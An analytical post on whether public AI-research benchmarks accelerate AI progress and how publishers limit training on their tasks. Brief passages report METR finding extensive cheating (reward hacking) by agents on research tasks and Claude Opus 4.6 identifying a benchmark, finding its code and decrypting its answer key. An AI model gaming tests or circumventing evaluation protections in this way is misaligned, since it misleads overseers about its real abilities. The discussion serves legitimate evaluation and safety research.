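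Other parts of the argument now look weaker. Christiano guessed in 2023 that speeding up AI agents by one day would slow later progress by half a day, because developers would use up easy improvements sooner. He also thought an extra day was probably worth at least twice as much once AI became very powerful. If so, the acceleration does no net harm, since the half day gained later is worth at least as much as the day lost now. But he expected a large later slowdown only where investment was low, and AI agents now receive a great deal of investment. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, but METR has since found extensive cheating on its own research tasks.

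Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, similarly argued for harder tests of agents' abilities relevant to global catastrophes, partly because agents already scored at or near the maximum on some existing tests. The critics reply that a warning from such tests has no value if nobody acts on it.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, to roughly twice the earlier pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's recent investigation that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The main public evidence of acceleration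 is an index that combines benchmark scores. Outsiders would know much less without benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the three suites were needed or that anyone will respond to this evidence.

For a third group, the answer depends on whether developers have equally good internal benchmarks. If they do, a public release mostly informs everyone else. Anthropic has at least some internal benchmarks. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that included internal AI research evaluation suites.

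But internal tests also become too easy as models improve. One post in a LessWrong discussion thread started by wunan notes that Anthropic described all its AI research evaluations as close to saturation, meaning that its models scored near the maximum. A company in that position might find a harder public suite useful. Smaller developers may never have had good internal tests.

Anthropic seems to believe that some information about its research would help competitors. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions covered much more than benchmark results, so they don't show that publishing a test is equally risky. They suggest that developers differ in what they know privately, which makes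 it hard to claim that a release tells no developer anything new.

### Why higher scores may not mean faster research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that benchmarks such as MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench mostly test work related to software engineering. Real research has vaguer goals, takes longer, requires coordination between projects and gives messier feedback. The benchmarks also test agents working alone, although companies may get more from people and AI working together. Rising scores can therefore show that automated research is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

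Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and choosing a direction. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. METR's November 2026 tests included some work of this kind. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

This matters because the parts of research that AI can't do may hold back the rest. Toner and colleagues describe one future in which AI automates coding and experiments, but the work people still have to do limits overall progress. In another, the work that AI speeds up helps AI overcome those bottlenecks, and progress keeps accelerating. Better scores on engineering tasks are consistent with either future.

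Even a real gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Cotra treats progress as the combined result of better methods and more computing for training. For AI to double the overall pace while computing keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which implies that they originally supplied between half and two thirds of progress. Finding better methods requires both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the pace at which methods improve rises only by the square root of any speedup in labour.

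In the same model, if agents trained on competitions made a company's researchers 10% more productive, methods would improve √1.1, or about 1.049, times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by about 2.4% to 3.3%. The 10% gain in real work is an assumption. No study has shown whether, or by how much, a higher medal rate raises productivity.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR says the lower figure may arise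 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If tuning explains the gap, using benchmarks as score targets or training on similar tasks can distort the measure people use to detect acceleration.

Other measures have problems too. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Staff surveys are less reliable. METR (2026) found that one at Anthropic provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and wording.

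This evidence makes it more important to know whether public research suites contributed to the acceleration, though it doesn't show whether they did. If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, a small improvement in research agents could matter more than it would have in 2024.

### What would separate the routes?

Training on the suite and using its score as a target both raise the score, so the score can't show which use speeds up research more. Researchers would have to look at what happens when developers can no longer use the suite in one of these ways, or at what developers did before their research sped up.

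| Observation | Points to training use | Points to the score target |
|---|---|---|
| A leaderboard closes but its tasks stay public | Agents keep improving at the same rate | Improvement slows |
| A publisher releases scores but no tasks or graders | Little progress follows | About as much progress follows as after an open release |
| A developer's research speeds up | The change follows training on research tasks | The change follows a new method or priority adopted after a poor score |
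| A developer's spending changes | More computing goes to training on research tasks | More staff time goes to the skills that the public test measures |

MLE-bench's leaderboard has stopped accepting entries, but this only partly tests the first row because teams still publish and compare their own medal rates. A better test would be whether new projects keep training on Kaggle-style tasks after they stop reporting MLE-bench scores.

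For the last two rows, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies measure things such as how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its computing between activities, and how much less computing it needs each year to reach the same performance. To identify the cause, a company would also need to record which training runs used public tasks or their format, and why it started those runs.

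An experiment could measure the overlap directly. Four comparable teams would start with the same model and the same amount of computing. Two would be allowed to train on a public suite and copies of it, and two would not. Within each pair, one team would regularly see how its agent scored against outside competitors. After six months, researchers would use each team's agent on real projects, and the experimenters would measure how much faster they worked. The results would replace the invented numbers in the four rows of the table above. With only four teams, differences in talent could easily hide the effect, so the experiment would need many teams or several repetitions. Using small models would make it far cheaper.

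The effect on investment is the hardest to observe. Someone might fund a research agent because of a higher score from months earlier, and neither the score nor the training logs would show the connection. Funders' internal memos might show it if they included the results behind the decision.

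## What can publishers do to limit training on their tasks?

People who publish a benchmark can ask developers not to train on it, hide parts of it, or keep all of it private. Most of these measures help to keep answers out of training data. Fewer stop a developer from practising on the tasks, and hardly any stop it from building similar ones. The table runs roughly from the weakest measure to the strongest:

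| Measure | Prevents leaked answers | Prevents training on the tasks | Prevents imitation of the format | Main cost to outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | If people cooperate | If people cooperate | No | Almost none |
| Marker string | Partly | Only accidental training | No | Almost none |
| Password on solutions | From most web crawlers | No | No | One extra step |
| Licence terms | Partly | If developers obey them | No | Legal doubts about permitted uses |
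| Private test set | For the hidden tasks | For the hidden tasks | No | Nobody can inspect the hidden tasks |
| Access on request | Mostly | If developers keep their promises | No | Delays and refusals |
| Publisher runs the test | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Waiting for the publisher |
| Results without tasks | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Nobody can check the tasks |

### Requests, marker strings and passwords

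METR released RE-Bench under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material. In the repository, METR informally asks people not to publish unprotected solutions, not to give the material to services that might train on it, and not to use it "to train or otherwise improve the abilities of frontier models". METR makes an exception for use "as part of the intended use-case". It describes this as "the development or implementation of dangerous capability evaluations" whose purpose is "determining limits and required mitigations for safe capability scaling".

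The words "otherwise improve" seem to cover search and scaffold tuning as well as reinforcement learning. But the request mentions only frontier models, so a university group could apparently train a small open model on the tasks without violating it. The exception presumably lets a developer fine-tune a model on the tasks to find out how dangerous it could become. METR doesn't say what should happen to that model afterwards, though it would be just as capable whatever the reason for training it.

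No leading developer appears to have reported training on RE-Bench, but developers publish so little about their training tasks that this is only weak evidence of compliance. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, likewise combines an MIT licence with a statement that nobody should train on the data, on the grounds that training would inflate the scores.

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that a publisher puts in a benchmark's files. Developers who collect text from the web can search for the string and delete any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large set of language tasks, introduced the practice in 2022. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it only works if developers know about the string and choose to act on it.

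Compliance is mixed. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that it removed documents that contained known canary strings or shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark. Some material still got through, including reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics contest. On one of these, the model's working ended with 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237, which it had probably memorised.

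Google filters its training data by searching for benchmark questions rather than canary strings, according to the LessWrong post *Reasons to care about canary strings*. This catches copies of a question that lack the string, but it misses text that discusses a benchmark without repeating its questions. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce BIG-bench's canary string, but that doesn't prove they trained on the benchmark's tasks, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI testing.

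Canary strings do very little to prevent or detect reinforcement learning on a benchmark. A developer that deliberately uses RE-Bench as a training environment has no reason to filter out files that contain the string, and the string may not reveal the training afterwards. A model memorises a string by learning to predict it, but Zhou and colleagues, for example, update their model only on tokens that the agent wrote. The task files are input, so the model could train on them for weeks without learning the string.

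The string can also help a publisher look for leaks. The software for *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, searches a model's output for a 28-character string and for near matches. It measures similarity as

1 − (number of edits needed ÷ length of the longer string)

A copy with two wrong characters scores 1 − 2/28, or about 0.93. The same string appears in the public repository and on every item of a private test set, so a model that reproduces it may have seen leaked private items or only the public files. Using a different string for the private items would distinguish these cases.

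METR also puts the solutions to some RE-Bench tasks in password-protected archives and publishes the password next to them. This is meant to stop only automatic crawlers, and it may not stop capable agents. In two runs on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark with encrypted answers, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, found its code and decrypted the answer key, according to PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. Even without the solutions, a developer can use the instructions, starting code and grader for reinforcement learning.

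### Licences

A publisher can make a request not to train on its tasks legally binding by putting it in the licence. Some rely on existing licences instead. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a software benchmark, uses code under copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Its developers say this makes the code unlikely to appear in the training sets of proprietary models. This assumes that companies avoid training on copyleft code, and it is legally unsettled whether copyleft terms extend to a model trained on it.

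Other publishers remove restrictions so that companies can use their tasks. *DARE-bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, includes a subset without share-alike, non-commercial or unclear licences, because such terms might limit its use in developing proprietary models. This suggests that its publishers expect at least some companies to check licence terms.

Licences are hard to enforce because any violation happens inside the company training the model. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face have licences restricting how people may use them, and argues that better tools are needed to check whether users comply. A ban on training on particular tasks would be even harder to check, because a finished model contains no list of the tasks it was trained on. Restrictive terms may therefore deter cautious researchers more than developers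 who are willing to ignore them.

Copyright protects a benchmark's files but not the idea behind them, so a developer that writes its own tasks in the same style doesn't need the publisher's permission.

### Keeping tasks private

Publishers can release some tasks and hide the rest. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), another software benchmark, released 731 of its 1,865 tasks. It keeps 276 private because they come from startups' own code, but publishes models' scores on them. It also keeps the other 858 private to test for overfitting. These resemble the public tasks but use different code. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on these, its developer may have trained on the public ones. The comparison can't detect training on imitations of the tasks, which would raise both scores.

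A publisher can also give out tasks only on request. A checklist in *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, includes signed agreements in which developers promise not to train on the prompts. With these agreements, the publisher knows who has the files and can more easily take action against anyone who breaks the promise, but it still can't see the developers' training runs. Restricting access is likely to hurt students and independent researchers most, because they may lack the contacts or legal staff to get it.

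METR's later practice combines several of these measures. Most of the tasks in its time-horizon measurements come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes four levels of privacy for these tasks, from tasks only METR has seen to tasks whose solutions are online. In a reply to the notes, METR classed RE-Bench as having public problems but no public solutions, as far as it could tell. The measurements also use SWAA, a set of very short tasks that METR had not published.

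Private tasks can leak before release. In *Bounty*, a call for new tasks, METR told contributors to keep instructions and solutions off the public web and to turn off ChatGPT's history while they worked. METR (2026) later reported that in May attackers probed its public infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

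METR normally runs these tests itself, so developers don't need the files. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each measurement involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks. As of May 2026, recent models without a result included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For open models, METR uses only hosting companies that agree not to keep data, because the model has to read the private tasks to attempt them. When a developer hosts its own model, METR presumably has to trust a similar promise.

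### Why the score is easier to protect than the pace

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at RE-Bench's GPU task but also wants to respect METR's request. Its engineers could choose 50 other GPU programs, write a slow version of each, and reward the model for reducing the logarithm of the runtime, all without using METR's files. RE-Bench would remain a reasonable test because the model had never seen its tasks, but the model would have had far more practice at speeding up GPU programs than RE-Bench could have given it.

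The teams behind Frontis-MA1 and MLExpert already do the equivalent for MLE-bench, by training on other Kaggle competitions.

Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones if the publisher describes them. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the HCAST paper lists its tasks in order of how long they take people. Most of the 1.5- to 3.5-hour tasks are cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning engineering. A developer that wanted a longer time horizon could buy similar tasks from companies such as Mercor or Surge without seeing any HCAST files.

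Developers also have a reason to keep benchmark scores meaningful. A developer that trains on a benchmark's own tasks loses a useful test of its model, and may be embarrassed if the model fails on hidden tasks. It loses very little by training on imitations instead. Requests and canary strings can therefore work quite well against contamination, because they help developers avoid something they already partly want to avoid, but they give developers no reason to hold back from improving research agents.

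To slow imitation, a publisher would have to withhold the design itself, including the task descriptions, the scoring rule and perhaps the kind of skill being tested. This is worthwhile only if others would struggle to come up with the same design. Good tests of research judgement may be harder to reinvent than Kaggle's format, which was easy. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A publisher with a new way to grade research judgement therefore has more reason to keep its design private than one with another set of prediction tasks.

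### Are small or slow suites safer?

Having few tasks that each need a lot of hardware offers some protection against direct training. RE-Bench has seven tasks, and METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* specifies a machine with one to six H100 GPUs for each. The tasks may also be too easy for newer models to learn much from. In a Stanford database built from run logs that METR released, Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 62% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 97%. If those rates applied to every task, a group of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures about 98% of the time for the older model but only about 19% for the newer one. A developer could still reward small improvements in the underlying scores.

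Neither protection covers imitations of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues' method produced about 15 fast artificial tasks for each slow original. At that rate, RE-Bench's seven tasks would yield just over 100, but the method would probably be harder to apply to them because some depend on scale. An agent can't learn much about predicting the best settings for a large training run if every run in its practice tasks is tiny. The GPU task doesn't have this problem, because it is already quick to score.

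Making a suite slow on purpose would also hurt university groups more than the leading developers it is meant to hinder. A leading developer can afford thousands of GPU hours or build a faster version, but a university group may not be able to run the original even once.

### The case for openness

Published data lets outsiders check important claims. The HCAST contributor recalculated METR's time-horizon trend without the tasks whose human completion times were only estimates. The trend hardly changed and still implied that AI would do month-long tasks before 2030. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic used METR's disclosures to show that 97 of the 170 tasks came from HCAST and that about 34% of all HCAST tasks had public solutions. Both checks used information about the tasks and required few of the task files.

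Other faults are visible only in the tasks. When METR revised its suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their graders were easy to fool or their scoring had errors. Outsiders could not have found such faults in tasks that only METR had seen. METR also added 73 tasks, and its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, partly because of the new mix of tasks and partly by chance.

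Scrutiny is hardest when a publisher releases conclusions without the evidence. For example, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October 2026 assessment. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Publishers who withhold tasks could similarly describe what they have withheld and how much their results depend on it.

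Public tasks matter most to researchers who have no private ones. For example, an outside researcher could try to reproduce METR's findings about cheating on RE-Bench only because METR had released the tasks. If METR had kept them private, leading developers could have written seven replacement tasks of their own, but independent researchers would have had to rely on METR's account.
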